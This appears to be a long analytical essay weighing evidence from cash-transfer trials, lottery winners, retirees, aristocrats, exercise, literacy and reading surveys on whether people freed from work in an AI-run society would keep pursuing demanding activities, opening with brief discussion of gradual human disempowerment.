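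Barnett's point about the law is good, but the protection he describes comes from people who need it themselves. A shopkeeper wants the courts to punish whoever robs her neighbour, because she could be robbed next. Powerful AI systems wouldn't need a law that protected humans. They might want secure property among themselves and find it awkward to exclude humans, but plenty of societies with strict property laws have taken land from people those laws didn't cover. Retired people can also protect themselves by voting. People without any power would depend on the AI systems' goodwill. That goodwill might last for a thousand years, and they might live very well, but they couldn't ensure that it continued.

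*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes a more modest case that fits an AI-run society better, since it concerns AI systems whose goals match people's. The essay calls humans selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and suggests that handing decisions to better decision-makers could increase people's effective control of their situation. A patient gets more of what she wants by letting a good surgeon control the operation, but she can still refuse consent or find another surgeon next time. The decline that Barnett is willing to accept might leave people unable to do either.

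### What this position gives up

Defenders of chosen challenges almost entirely concede that such challenges can't preserve collective control. Personal agency can survive as a game, but people have collective control only if their decisions take effect. Marta's city could hold fiercely contested elections to a council whose rulings the planning system ignored. The candidates would need courage and skill, and the voters might love the elections, but none of them would be governing the city. Karpathy expects knowledge to become a sport like powerlifting, but that wouldn't give people collective control either.

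Bostrom's point about purposes that need a human offers a partial answer. If residents want people to decide which halls close, only decisions by people will satisfy them, however good the planning system is. That gives whoever runs the system a reason to leave the choice to the residents, but it doesn't force them to.

People who lose collective control can then lose their games as well. A quartet needs a hall and climbers need access to a mountain, and somebody decides who gets them. Danaher admits that inequalities of power would remain in his utopia, but hopes they would matter less once nobody had to work to survive. They would matter less to someone with a bad boss. But everybody would still depend on whoever controlled the supplies, and Marta lost her rehearsal hall even though she had no boss.

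The position also concedes to those who fear enfeeblement that people can always walk away from an unnecessary obstacle. A farmer who hates getting up at five does it anyway because the cows need milking, but someone who has chosen to learn the cello can quit at any time. Suits, Bostrom and Danaher explain how a life of chosen challenges could be good, but not why most people would choose one. The passengers on the Axiom were free to take up such challenges and didn't. For most people to live well in this way, the argument from diverse interests would have to be right about most people, not only about those who already love something difficult.

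## What people do when they no longer have to work

Optimists expect people who no longer need a wage to take up demanding pursuits of their own, while those who fear enfeeblement expect most people to drift into passive leisure. No society has freed everyone from work, but charities, lotteries, pension funds and rich parents have freed some people from part or all of it, and researchers have studied what those people did next.

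How people use their freed time matters more than whether they keep their jobs. Someone who keeps working without needing the money may love the job or may not know what else to do, and someone who quits may be learning to build boats or watching television. The optimists' case would be stronger if ordinary people, and not just the well educated, spent much of their freed time practising, studying, making things or taking part in public life, and kept it up for years. If people of all backgrounds spent most of it on screens and rest, that would support the pessimists, especially if the share grew the longer they had been free.

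### Monthly cash with no conditions

The most detailed evidence comes from a programme in Texas and Illinois, which Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) studied in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*. Two non-profits paid 1,000 people $1,000 a month for three years, to spend as they liked. A comparison group of 2,000 people got $50 a month. Participants were randomly assigned to the two groups. All were between 21 and 40 at the start and had fairly low incomes, so the larger payment raised household income by about 40%.

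The $1,000 payments lowered the share of people in work by 3.9 percentage points and cut their working time by about 1.4 hours a week. (The first version of the paper, from July 2024, reported a 2.0-point fall in employment, which the researchers later revised.) To find out where the time went, the researchers asked participants to record their activities on their phones in 15-minute blocks, for a random weekday and a random weekend day each month. The largest share of the freed time went to leisure. Vivalt and colleagues could rule out even small average increases in time spent on exercise, self-improvement or childcare.

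The payments had no clear effect on how many people earned a degree, although recipients in their twenties may have studied slightly more. Recipients became more interested in starting a business, but few started one. Some of the new businesses were very small. A recipient might print T-shirts or buy a vending machine for their apartment block.

These results favour the pessimists, but 1.4 hours a week is only 12 minutes a day, which is too little time to learn something like the cello. The average is also misleading, because most of the fall in hours came from people who had no job. A fall of 3.9 points means that 39 more people in every thousand were without a job. If they account for the whole drop, each gained about 36 hours a week. Suppose four of them spent 20 of those hours learning to make violins. The average for all thousand would rise by less than five minutes a week, which would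 almost certainly not show up in the diaries. So the trial is decent evidence that most people don't use a little extra freedom to improve themselves, but a handful could easily have done so without being detected.

A German trial gave similar amounts to people who were better off to begin with. Mein Grundeinkommen, a charity funded by private donations, paid 107 people €1,200 a month for three years from 2021, and researchers compared them with 1,580 similar people who didn't get the money. More than two million people had applied. The participants were aged 21 to 40 and lived alone, and 94% already had paid work.

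*Basic income and labor supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025) found no fall in employment among people who received a basic income. Their working time fell by 1.3 hours a week, almost the same as in the American trial, and the share in training or education rose by 2.6 percentage points. With so few recipients, either change could be due to chance. Researchers at WU Vienna say that both the public and academic experts had expected a much larger effect on work.

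Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues (2025), in *Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency*, also asked participants how they spent their time. These are some of the averages during the programme:

| Hours a week | Recipients | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 17.8 | 18.1 |
| Friends | 9.8 | 8.5 |
| Education | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Sport | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| Volunteering | 1.3 | 0.9 |

Only the extra time with friends is too large to be explained by chance. The money didn't lead people to spend more time on entertainment, which counts against the pessimists' view, but it didn't clearly lead them to do anything difficult. Recipients volunteered about 40% more than the comparison group, but the margin of error runs from slightly less volunteering to almost twice as much.

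Recipients felt more in charge of their lives. Their ratings of their own autonomy rose by about a third of a standard deviation, a fairly large effect for a payment of this kind. But a person can feel autonomous without carrying out any project, so this is evidence of only part of personal agency. When the researchers asked recipients an open-ended question at the end about what the money had changed, 37% mentioned their work or education and 38% mentioned leisure activities.

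Bohmann and colleagues think the German payments changed people's lives more than the American ones did because each German recipient lived alone and could decide how to spend the money, whereas American recipients typically shared theirs with a household of about three. Germany's public health insurance and welfare benefits also left recipients with fewer emergencies to pay for. An AI-run society would provide for basic needs too, so in this respect it would be closer to the German trial.

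Both groups knew their payments would stop after three years, so a 30-year-old who gave up a career to study sculpture would have had to find another job at 33. The American recipients did search harder for jobs in the final year. A large windfall gives people freedom that lasts longer.

### Lottery winners and heirs

In *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues (2017) followed 200,937 working-age Swedes who had taken part in lotteries. They compared people with the same chance of winning each prize, such as those with the same number of tickets in the same draw, so only luck determined who won more.

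A Swedish lottery prize of a million kronor, about $140,000, was worth roughly six years of a typical Swede's disposable income at the time. It reduced the winner's annual earnings by 5.5% and working time by 1.3 hours a week, and lowered the chance that they worked at all by about two percentage points. The drop in earnings lasted more than ten years. Winners were no more likely than anyone else to change their employer or occupation, and Cesarini and colleagues found that their income from self-employment fell by 7.7% on average. That fall is slight evidence against the optimistic view that people with enough money would start the businesses they had always wanted to run, such as a workshop.

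American lottery winners cut back further on work. In *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth*, Golosov, Graber and colleagues (2023) used tax records to measure how people's earnings changed after they won a state lottery between 1999 and 2016. For every extra $100 of wealth, a household earned about $2.30 less a year, so a $100,000 win would lower its earnings by $2,300 a year. They also found that a household earns about 50 cents less for each extra dollar of unearned income it has to use in a given year.

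Households in the top quarter of incomes gave up $3.10 for every $100, and those in the bottom quarter gave up $1.30. The richer households may not have freed up any more time, because a lawyer loses far more pay than a cleaner by taking an hour off. The difference therefore doesn't show that people with good jobs are the most eager to leave them.

Most winners in both countries kept working. This could mean that they would stay active in any circumstances, as people often assume, but it could equally mean that they depend on their jobs for purpose and company, and an AI-run society would take those jobs away. Tax records can't settle this, because they show how much people's earnings fell but not how they spent their free time.

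Andrew Carnegie, the steel magnate, wrote in 1891 that a parent who leaves his son enormous wealth "generally deadens the talents and energies of the son". The economists Douglas Holtz-Eakin, David Joulfaian and Harvey Rosen tested this in *The Carnegie Conjecture* (1993), using the tax returns of Americans who had inherited money in the early 1980s. Among single people who inherited more than $150,000, roughly half a million dollars in today's money, about 18% had left work within about three years, compared with fewer than 5% of those who inherited less than $25,000.

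Carnegie was right that inheritance draws people out of work, though more than four in five heirs to larger sums kept working. These figures may understate the effect, because many heirs expect the money and can work less years before it arrives. Jeffrey Brown, Courtney Coile and Scott Weisbenner (2010) followed older Americans and found that an inheritance made them more likely to retire, particularly when they hadn't expected it. Carnegie also claimed that heirs lead less useful lives. Tax returns can't settle that, because they don't show whether an heir left an office job to run a youth orchestra or to play golf.

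### Retirement

Pensioners are by far the largest group of people who don't have to work, and their days are well documented. Americans aged 15 and over averaged a little over five hours of leisure and sport a day in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026). They spent 2 hours 37 minutes of that on video and 35 minutes socialising, according to a trade body's analysis of the survey reported in PPC Land's *VAB finds video holds 51% of US leisure time* (2026).

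Older people rest more but don't socialise more. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Americans age 15 and over read for an average of 16 minutes* (2026), people aged 65 and over spent about 34 minutes a day relaxing and thinking, compared with 22 minutes for those aged 55 to 64 and 15 for those aged 25 to 34. They also spent 34 minutes socialising, six minutes less than people ten years younger. In earlier rounds of the survey, Americans over 65 watched more than four hours of television a day, but spent well under an hour on exercise and volunteering combined and almost no time on education.

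These figures count against the optimists only to the extent that retirement resembles life in a society run by AI. Retired people have the time, most have enough money, and they have had a whole working life to find out what they like. But some are ill or frail, and many have lost the friends they used to do things with, so the amount of television a 75-year-old watches is weak evidence of what a healthy 30-year-old would do.

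In the Austrian village of Marienthal, the textile mill closed around 1930 and left most families without work. The social scientists Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel moved in to study them. The villagers had plenty of free time, and the workers' library had stopped charging for loans, but borrowing fell by about half in two years. Men stood about in the street, walked slowly and had trouble saying how they had spent the day. The villagers were very poor and hadn't chosen to stop working, so they are a bad match for people in a comfortable society. But age can't explain what happened, and poverty doesn't explain very well why they borrowed fewer books when loans were free.

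Jahoda later argued that besides money, a job gives people a structure to their day, contact with others and a shared purpose. A recent trial in the same village offered a guaranteed job to people who had been out of work for a long time. Economics for Inclusive Prosperity's *Welfare for the 21st century* (2026) reviews it among other experiments. Consistent with Jahoda's argument, the economists Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner found that the trial improved participants' sense of purpose and the structure of their days as well as their incomes. Optimists could plausibly answer that a choir or a football club can also provide structure, company and purpose. But somebody has to organise the club, and the villagers of Marienthal let many of theirs decline when they had the most time for them.

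Researchers also disagree about whether retirement damages the mind. Susann Rohwedder and Robert Willis started the argument with *Mental Retirement* (2010), which used surveys from the United States, England and eleven other European countries. Interviewers read people ten words and asked them to repeat as many as they could, immediately and again a few minutes later. In countries where more people had stopped working by their early sixties, people that age scored further below people in their early fifties.

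That could be because people with failing memories retire early. Rohwedder and Willis therefore used differences in pension rules, which affect when people retire but presumably not how well they remember words, and still found that early retirement considerably harmed memory. They suggested that many people had less to think about once they left work, and that workers who expect to retire soon have less reason to keep learning, so the decline may begin before they leave. Russell's worry about enfeeblement follows the same reasoning, except that in an AI-run society nobody would expect to need their skills at any age.

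Later researchers found weaknesses in this result. Paul Bingley and Alessandro Martinello (2013) pointed out that older people in countries with later pension ages tended to have more schooling, which helps people remember words. Once they accounted for schooling, much of the effect went away. Norma Coe and colleagues (2012) looked at Americans whose employers had offered them early retirement deals. They found no clear harm to office workers, and signs that manual workers might have benefited.

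Baowen Xue and colleagues (2018) tested more than 3,000 British civil servants repeatedly before and after they retired, and found that their verbal memory declined 38% faster after retirement. Other abilities, such as reasoning, did not decline faster. While they were working, people in senior jobs had lost verbal memory more slowly than their juniors, but this advantage disappeared when they retired.

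Retirement probably harms some people's memory, though less than Rohwedder and Willis first thought, and the harm seems to depend on how demanding the job was. If so, many people who retire from demanding jobs don't replace them with anything as demanding. Optimists would have to explain why, since senior civil servants are the people one would most expect to learn Korean or write a history of their village.

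### Millionaires and aristocrats

Evidence about the rich is more favorable to the optimists. Paul Smeets, Ashley Whillans, Rene Bekkers and Michael Norton (2020) asked more than 800 Dutch millionaires how they spent their time and compared them with over 1,200 other Dutch people. The millionaires worked about as much as the comparison group. They spent more of their free time on active leisure, such as exercise and volunteering, and less on passive leisure, such as watching television. They also had more control over what they did at work.

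Many of these people probably got rich because they were energetic, though. The survey is good evidence that money and comfort don't stop people who are already driven, but it shows little about what comfort would do to everybody else. Comparing people who built a fortune with people who were born with one would be more useful.

Karpathy offers aristocrats and the ancient Greeks as evidence that people freed from work spend much of their time flourishing. Athens is a poor example of what happens when work stops. In *Mass and Elite in Democratic Athens* (1989), the historian Josiah Ober describes a city in which only a small minority of citizens were rich enough to live without working. Most citizens farmed, traded or practised a craft, and many of them still found time to attend the assembly and sit on juries, which makes Athens an encouraging example of working people taking part in politics.

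European aristocrats did not have to work, and many of them became very good at things. In *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899), the economist Thorstein Veblen argued that upper-class people learned dead languages, perfect manners and racehorse breeding because these took years and earned nothing, which proved that they had time to waste. Veblen was a satirist as much as a historian, and he gave few references. If he was right, though, the desire for status can keep difficult and useless skills alive for centuries, as optimists expect. But a useless skill shows leisure only when most people are too busy to learn it. In an AI-run society everybody would have the time, so such skills would bring status only if people admired the skills themselves.

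Although the courtiers of Versailles were not passive, their loss of power brings them close to the WALL-E scenario. In *The Court Society*, the sociologist Norbert Elias described how Louis XIV kept the great nobles of France at court, where they competed for privileges such as handing the king his shirt in the morning. This took tact, self-discipline and constant attention, and it kept them busy while the king ran the country. They had plenty of skill and ambition but much less independent power than their grandfathers, who had raised armies.

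Individual aristocrats varied widely, which fits the argument from diverse interests. Charles Darwin lived on family money and spent eight years studying barnacles. The politician Charles James Fox gambled so heavily as a young man that his father had to pay off debts of more than £100,000, a huge sum in the 1770s. But he also read Greek for pleasure and became one of the best speakers in Parliament. Examples like these, however many historians collect, don't show what share of leisured people were like Darwin or Fox.

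Karpathy's claim holds for some aristocrats, but their interests came from their upbringing as well as their free time. Tutors drilled them in languages, riding, music and dancing from early childhood, and their families expected them to enter government, the Church or the army. They are therefore better evidence for the Effective Altruism Forum essay's view that serious interests need early training than for the idea that people find such interests by themselves.

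### Free time when everyone else is at work

Nearly all of these people lived in societies where most adults had jobs, so a lottery winner who quit would have had few friends free on a weekday. Using a survey of about half a million Americans, Cristobal Young and Chaeyoon Lim (2014) found that unemployed people's happiness rises at weekends almost as much as employed people's, even though the unemployed have the same amount of free time every day. They seem to enjoy it more when other people are free too.

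This could bias the evidence in either direction. If people stay in their jobs partly because their friends are all at work, lottery studies underestimate how many would stop once everybody could. But they also underestimate how much people would do together if everyone were free during the week. Marta, for example, could find the three other players she needs much more easily if nobody had to be in an office.

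Retirees could also mislead us in both directions. Their age makes them less active than younger people would be, but most of them learned to work hard, keep appointments and finish things over a forty-year career. People who grew up in an AI-run society would be younger and fitter but would never have had that practice. A fair test would require giving a whole community a permanent income large enough to live on and following it until the children had grown up. Optimists would have strong evidence if those children took up difficult things as often as their grandparents had, while pessimists would have it if fewer people did so in each generation, even with good teachers and clubs available.

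Since 1982, Alaska has paid nearly all its residents a permanent yearly dividend from its oil fund. Bernhard and colleagues cite a study by Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu, who found that the dividend had no effect on employment, though it raised part-time work by 1.8 percentage points. But the dividend was only $1,606 in 2019, which is too little to live on.

In the 1990s the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians in North Carolina opened a casino and began to share part of the profits equally among its adult members, about $4,000 a year each in the early years. Randall Akee and colleagues (2010) used a study already following local children to compare Cherokee families with neighbours who got nothing. Parents didn't work less. Children from the poorest Cherokee households had about one more year of schooling by age 21 than they would have had without the payments, and they got into less trouble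 with the law. This is the best result here for the optimists because it concerns a whole community and the next generation, but those children could still expect their schooling to get them a better job.

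## How effort and skill are spread across rich societies

Average effort can be the same in a population where everybody does a little and one where a few people do a great deal. This matters for the argument from diverse interests, which depends on people differing widely and on many of them being energetic. Critics accept that energetic people exist, but think the group is small, shrinking, or mostly made up of people with money and good schooling. Surveys of whole populations can test these claims better than studies of lottery winners or pensioners, because they show who makes an effort as well as the total amount.

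### Two towns with the same average

Physical effort is the closest precedent for what AI may do to mental effort, because engines, lifts and washing machines have already removed most of the need for physical work in rich countries. Althoff, Sosič and colleagues (2017), in *Large-scale physical activity data reveal worldwide activity inequality*, used smartphone motion sensors to count the daily steps of 717,527 people in 111 countries. They used the Gini coefficient, which Trammell applies to incomes, to describe how unevenly steps are spread among people within a country.

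The Gini coefficient is the average gap between two people picked at random (the same person may be picked twice), divided by twice the overall average. Suppose the four residents of Northtown walk 4,000, 5,000, 5,000 and 6,000 steps a day, and the four residents of Southtown walk 2,000, 3,000, 6,000 and 9,000. Both towns average 5,000. The average gap is 750 steps in Northtown and 3,000 in Southtown, so their coefficients are 0.075 and 0.30.

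Daily steps are spread about as unequally in the United States as in Southtown. Americans and Mexicans averaged a similar number of steps a day, 4,774 and 4,692, but the American coefficient was higher, at 0.303 against 0.279. Obesity was also more common in the United States, at 27.7% against 18.1% in Mexico.

A spread can widen because enthusiasts do more or because other people do less, so optimists who welcome a wide spread as a sign that people live as they please may be mistaken. In the phone data, it widened mostly because people did less. The median man took 39% fewer steps in the most unequal countries than in the most equal ones, and the median woman took 58% fewer. The gap between men and women accounted for 43% of the inequality. The coefficient also rises when everyone's step count drops by the same amount. If each resident of Southtown walked 1,000 fewer steps, the coefficient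 would rise from 0.30 to 0.375, although the gaps between residents would stay the same.

Phone step counts miss football and swimming, because people leave their phones in the changing room. People who install a fitness app are probably richer and keener on their health than their neighbours. Walking also takes almost no skill. The study shows that people differ greatly in how much they move, but it does not show that many of them are striving at anything.

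### How many people go to the gym

The World Health Organization (WHO) recommends at least 150 minutes of moderate activity a week, or half as much vigorous activity. A brisk walk of 22 minutes a day is enough. Strain, Flaxman and colleagues (2024), in *National, regional, and global trends in insufficient physical activity among adults*, combined 507 surveys to estimate how many adults fall short:

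| Adults who fall short | 2000 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Low-income countries | 18.9% | 17.0% |
| Lower-middle-income countries | 21.4% | 38.2% |
| Upper-middle-income countries | 21.5% | 26.9% |
| High-income countries | 30.4% | 32.7% |
| Rich Western countries | 31.6% | 27.7% |
| Japan, South Korea and Singapore | 28.9% | 48.1% |

The surveys count activity at work, at home and while travelling, as well as exercise for its own sake. In Malawi only 2.7% of adults get too little physical activity, probably because many of them farm by hand and walk to market. The figure doesn't show how active Malawians would be if they had tractors and cars.

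Inactivity has moved in opposite directions in rich countries. In the West, it fell slightly over two decades even though work hardly became more strenuous, which lends some support to Karpathy's comparison between studying and going to the gym. In the three rich Asian countries it rose steeply, although the estimate for 2000 is very uncertain, with a range of 17% to 44%. The WHO's *Off track for 2030* notes that countries have diverged within every income group. Inactivity is highest in the United Arab Emirates, at 66%, and is above 50% in Kuwait, Qatar and Saudi Arabia. Those countries are rich and very hot, but neither wealth nor heat can be the whole explanation, because inactivity is also high in Portugal and Cuba.

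The surveys also rely on what people say about themselves. Japanese phone users were among the most active in the step-count study, yet Japan belongs to the group with the highest reported inactivity. Both measures may be right, since a slow walk to the station adds steps without counting as moderate exercise, but relying on only one could give the wrong impression.

Twenty-two minutes of walking is an easy standard that some people meet at work, so measuring the kind of exercise people do in gyms requires a stricter one. *Physical Activity Among Adults Aged 18 and Over* (Nazik Elgaddal and colleagues, US National Center for Health Statistics, 2022) counted only what Americans did in their leisure time. In 2020, 24.2% of adults did enough aerobic exercise and also trained their muscles at least twice a week, up from about 18% in 2008. Men with incomes of at least twice the poverty line were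 about twice as likely to do both as men below the line.

Distance running has grown much faster. The first New York City Marathon, in 1970, had 55 finishers, and the 2019 race had more than 50,000. According to *The State of Running 2019*, by the website RunRepeat, the average marathon time rose from about 3 hours 52 minutes in 1986 to about 4 hours 32 minutes in 2018. The slower times support the optimistic view, because they suggest that fairly ordinary people have joined the most dedicated runners. Still, the 2019 finishers came from all over the world, and there were few of them compared with New York's population of more than eight million.

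The gym analogy holds for roughly a quarter of Americans, and the share has been growing. Optimists can fairly say that this is far more than a few eccentrics. But machines haven't replaced the health benefits of exercise, and people who don't exercise get ill sooner. Failing to learn Korean has no such consequence. If a pill ever provided those benefits, gym membership would be a much better test of whether people make an effort for its own sake, and some members would presumably quit.

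### Reading and arithmetic

Mental effort is hard to measure directly, but the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, tests how well adults read and handle numbers. It ran its Survey of Adult Skills for the second time in 2022 and 2023, and 27 countries and regions took part in both rounds, in most cases 11 years apart. According to the OECD's *How adults’ proficiency in key information-processing skills has changed*, average literacy rose in only two of them, Finland and Denmark, while it was stable in 14 and fell in 11. Average numeracy rose in eight, was stable in 12 and fell in seven.

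The spread of literacy also widened and, as with walking, the distribution stretched mainly downwards. The gap between the strongest and weakest tenths of adults grew in 17 of the 27 places. The OECD's announcement, *Adult skills in literacy and numeracy declining or stagnating* (2024), attributed this to decline at the bottom and improvement at the top. But in the detailed results, literacy among the best readers improved in only six places. In seven others, including the United States, France and Japan, the gap grew because weak readers got worse while strong ones stayed the same.

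For someone worried about enfeeblement, this is bad news about the average person but fairly good news about the keenest. In 21 of the 27 places, strong readers did at least as well as their counterparts about a decade earlier. But the OECD's *Do Adults Have the Skills They Need to Thrive* reports that 18% of adults lack even the most basic proficiency in any of the skills tested. Those adults would find it very hard to follow a planning system's reasons for closing a hall, however much they cared about the hall.

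Some of the decline may come from changes in the test. About a quarter of people answered on paper in the first round, while everybody used a tablet in the second, and the texts were more often digital. The OECD found that ageing and immigration explained only a modest part of the decline. Chatbots can't explain much of it either, since ChatGPT came out while the second round was under way. Average literacy looks steadier over a longer period, as comparisons with tests from the 1990s show it changing by less than 20 points on a 500-point scale in every country except Poland and Sweden.

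People also spent longer in education between the two rounds, but this didn't make up for the losses. In 13 places, literacy fell even among people with university-level qualifications. Graduates become a less select group as more people go to university, so this doesn't prove that universities got worse. But it should worry anyone who expects more years of study alone to make people more skilled.

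Reading for pleasure is closer to the activities optimists have in mind, because nobody has to do it. *The decline in reading for pleasure over 20 years* (Bone, Bu and colleagues, 2025) analysed one-day diaries from 236,270 Americans. The share who read for pleasure on the day they recorded fell from 28% in 2004 to 16% in 2023, even though the survey counted magazines, e-readers and audiobooks.

People who still read on a given day read for longer, averaging 1 hour 37 minutes in 2023, up from 1 hour 23 minutes in 2003. The whole fall in American reading therefore came from more people not reading at all that day. Some of them were probably reading news sites and forums, which the diaries classify differently. But a long novel is harder to read than a forum, and people now spend the time they used to spend on novels on other things.

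### Dabbling in the arts

The Effective Altruism Forum essay *What Will We Do?* says that many people dabble in art, reading and civic life, but few commit to them. Many of its figures come originally from the Survey of Public Participation in the Arts, which the US National Endowment for the Arts runs every five years. Bone and colleagues report that 61% of adults in the 1992 survey had read a book for pleasure in the past year, compared with 49% in the latest survey, in 2022. The Pew Research Center's telephone surveys found no such fall. In both 2011 and 2021, about 75% of Americans said they had read a book in the past year. People tend to overstate how much they read, and they remember yesterday better than last year, so the time diaries deserve more trust than either survey.

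The arts survey found that in 2022 just over half of American adults had created or performed some kind of art in the past year, almost the same share as in 2017. Attendance at arts events fell from 54% to 48% over the same period, but the pandemic had closed theatres for part of it. Making art is more relevant to agency than attending events, and most people who made art seem to have kept doing so through the pandemic.

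The essay claims that only 2% of adults centre their lives on art. How much this matters depends on what "centre" means. Someone who practises the cello every morning might still say that her life centres on her friends. She would count as an artist if asked about daily practice, but might not if asked what matters most to her. The share of adults who are serious amateurs must lie between 2% and 50%, a range wide enough to be consistent with either side's view.

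The essay adds that 19% of Americans account for most of the books read. It also mentions one activity that has grown, meditation, which 18.3% of adults practised in 2022. The essay discounts this figure because it includes ten minutes of guided breathing with a phone app. That is reasonable, but the declines should get the same scrutiny, since some of the people who stopped reading may only ever have leafed through a magazine.

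### Whether people grow apart as they grow richer

If wealth frees people to follow their own tastes, people in rich countries should differ more from each other than people in poor ones do. Economists have tested a narrow version of this idea, that men and women differ more from each other in richer countries. Falk and Hermle (2018), in *Relationship of Gender Differences in Preferences to Economic Development and Gender Equality*, used a survey of 80,000 people in 76 countries that measured patience, trust, altruism, willingness to take risks, and how readily people reward kindness and punish unkindness.

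Falk and Hermle found larger differences between men's and women's preferences in richer countries. The correlation between national income per person (on a logarithmic scale) and an index combining six of these differences was 0.67. This fits the idea that poverty makes everybody pursue the same necessities, and that people follow their own preferences more once they have the money to do so. If social roles caused the differences, they would be expected to shrink as countries get richer and more equal.

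This supports the optimists less than it seems to, because the gaps between women and men are small. The largest one worldwide, in risk-taking, is 0.168 of a standard deviation. If people's scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen woman is more willing to take risks than a randomly chosen man about 45% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no gap. Nearly all the variety in human preferences is within each sex.

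Falk and Hermle's method also can't show whether that larger variety grows with wealth. Before comparing men with women, they rescaled each country's answers so that every country had the same overall spread. They got similar results without this step, but they were still comparing the average man with the average woman, and those averages could be identical in a country whose people vary widely.

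Researchers disagree about whether the pattern is real. *More on the Influence of Gender Equality on Gender Differences* (Cerioli and Formozov, 2024) repeated the analysis with standard measures of gender equality. It again found a link with wealth, but only a weak link with equality. *A Systematic Review and New Analyses of the Gender-Equality Paradox* (Herlitz, Hönig and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 54 articles and found that gender differences in personality and verbal ability were larger in countries with better living conditions, while differences in maths and in what people look for in a partner were smaller.

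The strongest doubts concern measurement. According to Uppsala University's *Western standards behind the gender-equality paradox* (2025), the psychologist Mathias Berggren became suspicious when he noticed that the most gender-equal countries were all Western. Western researchers design most of the questionnaires, and some questions work poorly in other cultures. Whether someone tends to vote for liberal politicians may reveal something about their personality in Sweden, but not in a country without free elections. When Berggren and his co-author R. Bergh reanalysed several earlier studies and accounted for cultural regions and data quality, the correlations disappeared. Their abstract, in *Simpson's Gender-Equality Paradox*, is a little more cautious, reporting that the link consistently weakened and in some cases reversed. University of Helsinki's *Refuting the gender-equality paradox*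 reports a separate complaint, that the usual statistical method is "highly misleading".

Falk and Hermle anticipated part of this. Their survey included choices between sums of money as well as self-descriptions, and the correlation with wealth was about the same for both. But they compared different countries at one moment. Kotschy and Sunde (2026), in *Gender gaps in patience, risk-taking, trust, and prosociality*, compared generations within the same country, using surveys of 460,000 people. The gaps between men and women were about a fifth smaller among people born in the 1980s than among those born in the 1950s. Many of those countries became much richer in between, so if wealth itself made men and women differ more, the gaps should have grown.

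Values differ between countries as well as between men and women. Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, examined the answers of 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. Countries moved apart on 27 of 40 questions. Between the first and latest surveys, the share of people who thought obedience an important quality in a child fell from 39% to 18% in Australia and rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan.

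This only partly supports the argument from diverse interests. Mill feared that people would grow alike until they could no longer imagine living differently, and forty years of trade and television haven't brought the world to that point. But Jackson and Medvedev compared national averages, which can diverge without people within any country becoming more varied. They also found that countries with similar incomes tended to have similar values, and that neighbouring countries had grown more alike. If AI made every country rich, some of the differences between them might disappear.

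### Choice or circumstance

The optimists assume that people differ because they want different things. If people differ because some had better schools, more money or a nicer street to walk down, the variation is weaker evidence of different interests.

Circumstances clearly matter to how much people read and how well. Americans with a postgraduate education were 2.79 times as likely to read for pleasure on a given day in 2023 as those with a high school education or less, and Bone and colleagues found that this gap had widened over twenty years. People with the highest incomes were 1.47 times as likely to read as those with the lowest. In most of the countries the OECD tested, literacy fell among adults whose parents had little education, which widened the gap between them and other adults.

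But schooling doesn't fully determine how much people read or how skilled they are. Only 16% of all Americans read on an average day, so a ratio of 2.79 means that at most about 45% of postgraduates did. Among those who read, people with little education read for as long as people with a lot. According to the OECD's *Proficiency in key information-processing skills among adults*, people with similar schooling can also differ markedly in skill, and some with few qualifications have become very capable through their jobs or by teaching themselves.

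Where people live affects how much they move. Arai, Kamada and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-level regional and socioeconomic inequalities in step counts*, studied 1.5 million Japanese phone users and found that average daily steps ranged from 4,026 in the least active municipality to 7,750 in the most active. People walked more in places with shops, services and well-connected streets nearby. In American cities, Althoff and colleagues estimated that an increase in walkability from Sacramento's level to Oakland's was associated with 868 more steps a day for a 40-year-old woman and 622 more for a man of the same age. Part of the difference may arise because keen walkers choose to live in such places. But people probably do much of their walking to get to the shops, and the planners of an AI-run city could design it for pedestrians or for hoverchairs.

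Less encouragingly for optimists, Arai and colleagues also found that in the most walkable areas, people without jobs took between 826 and 1,514 fewer steps a day than people with jobs. They walked less even though they had more free time and the app rewarded its users for walking. Some were no doubt ill or at home with small children. Still, commuting makes people walk without having to decide to, and hardly anyone would commute in an AI-run society.

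If circumstances explain much of the variation, that could support either side of the argument. An AI-run society could give everybody the money, health care, teaching and safe streets that active people tend to have now, and many more people might then become active. But educated people also have careers that reward reading and studying, and those rewards would disappear. Today's surveys can't separate the two effects, because the people with the most resources usually also have demanding jobs.

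If circumstances explained *all* of the variation in effort and skill, equal comfort would make people more alike. That would complicate the argument from diverse interests, because although everybody might become more active, which would be good, variety would no longer be the reason.

### Counting each person once

Some people will almost certainly keep striving. The best readers have mostly kept their skills, people who still read for pleasure now read for longer, and thousands of people pay to run marathons. Whether most people strive depends on what counts as striving. Two-thirds of adults in high-income countries do the equivalent of a short brisk walk each day, and about half of Americans make some kind of art in a given year. But only a minority do more demanding activities. A quarter exercise seriously in their free time, and a sixth read on a given day.

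Low figures for cellists, climbers and people who study philosophy can't show that most people are passive, because the share of people who do something demanding also depends on how much these groups overlap. Suppose there are ten demanding pursuits and 5% of people take up each one. If the same people do all ten, 5% of the population does something demanding. If nobody does more than one, 50% does. If people take up each pursuit independently of the others, the share is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

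The true overlap between people who read and people who exercise is probably considerable, because both habits are more common among people with more education and income. But surveys of reading or the arts rarely include plumbers who restore motorcycles or grandmothers who run the village fête. We would learn more from a survey of whether people are working at anything difficult, and how long they have kept it up, than from another decade of figures on reading.

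The claim that the share of strivers will hold steady has the least support. Exercise has grown in some rich countries and declined in others, and people may have left one pursuit for another, as the argument from diverse interests would predict. Reading has declined most clearly. Bone and colleagues estimate the decline at 3% a year. At that rate, the share of people who read on an average day would fall from 16% to 8% in about 23 years and to less than 1% in a century.

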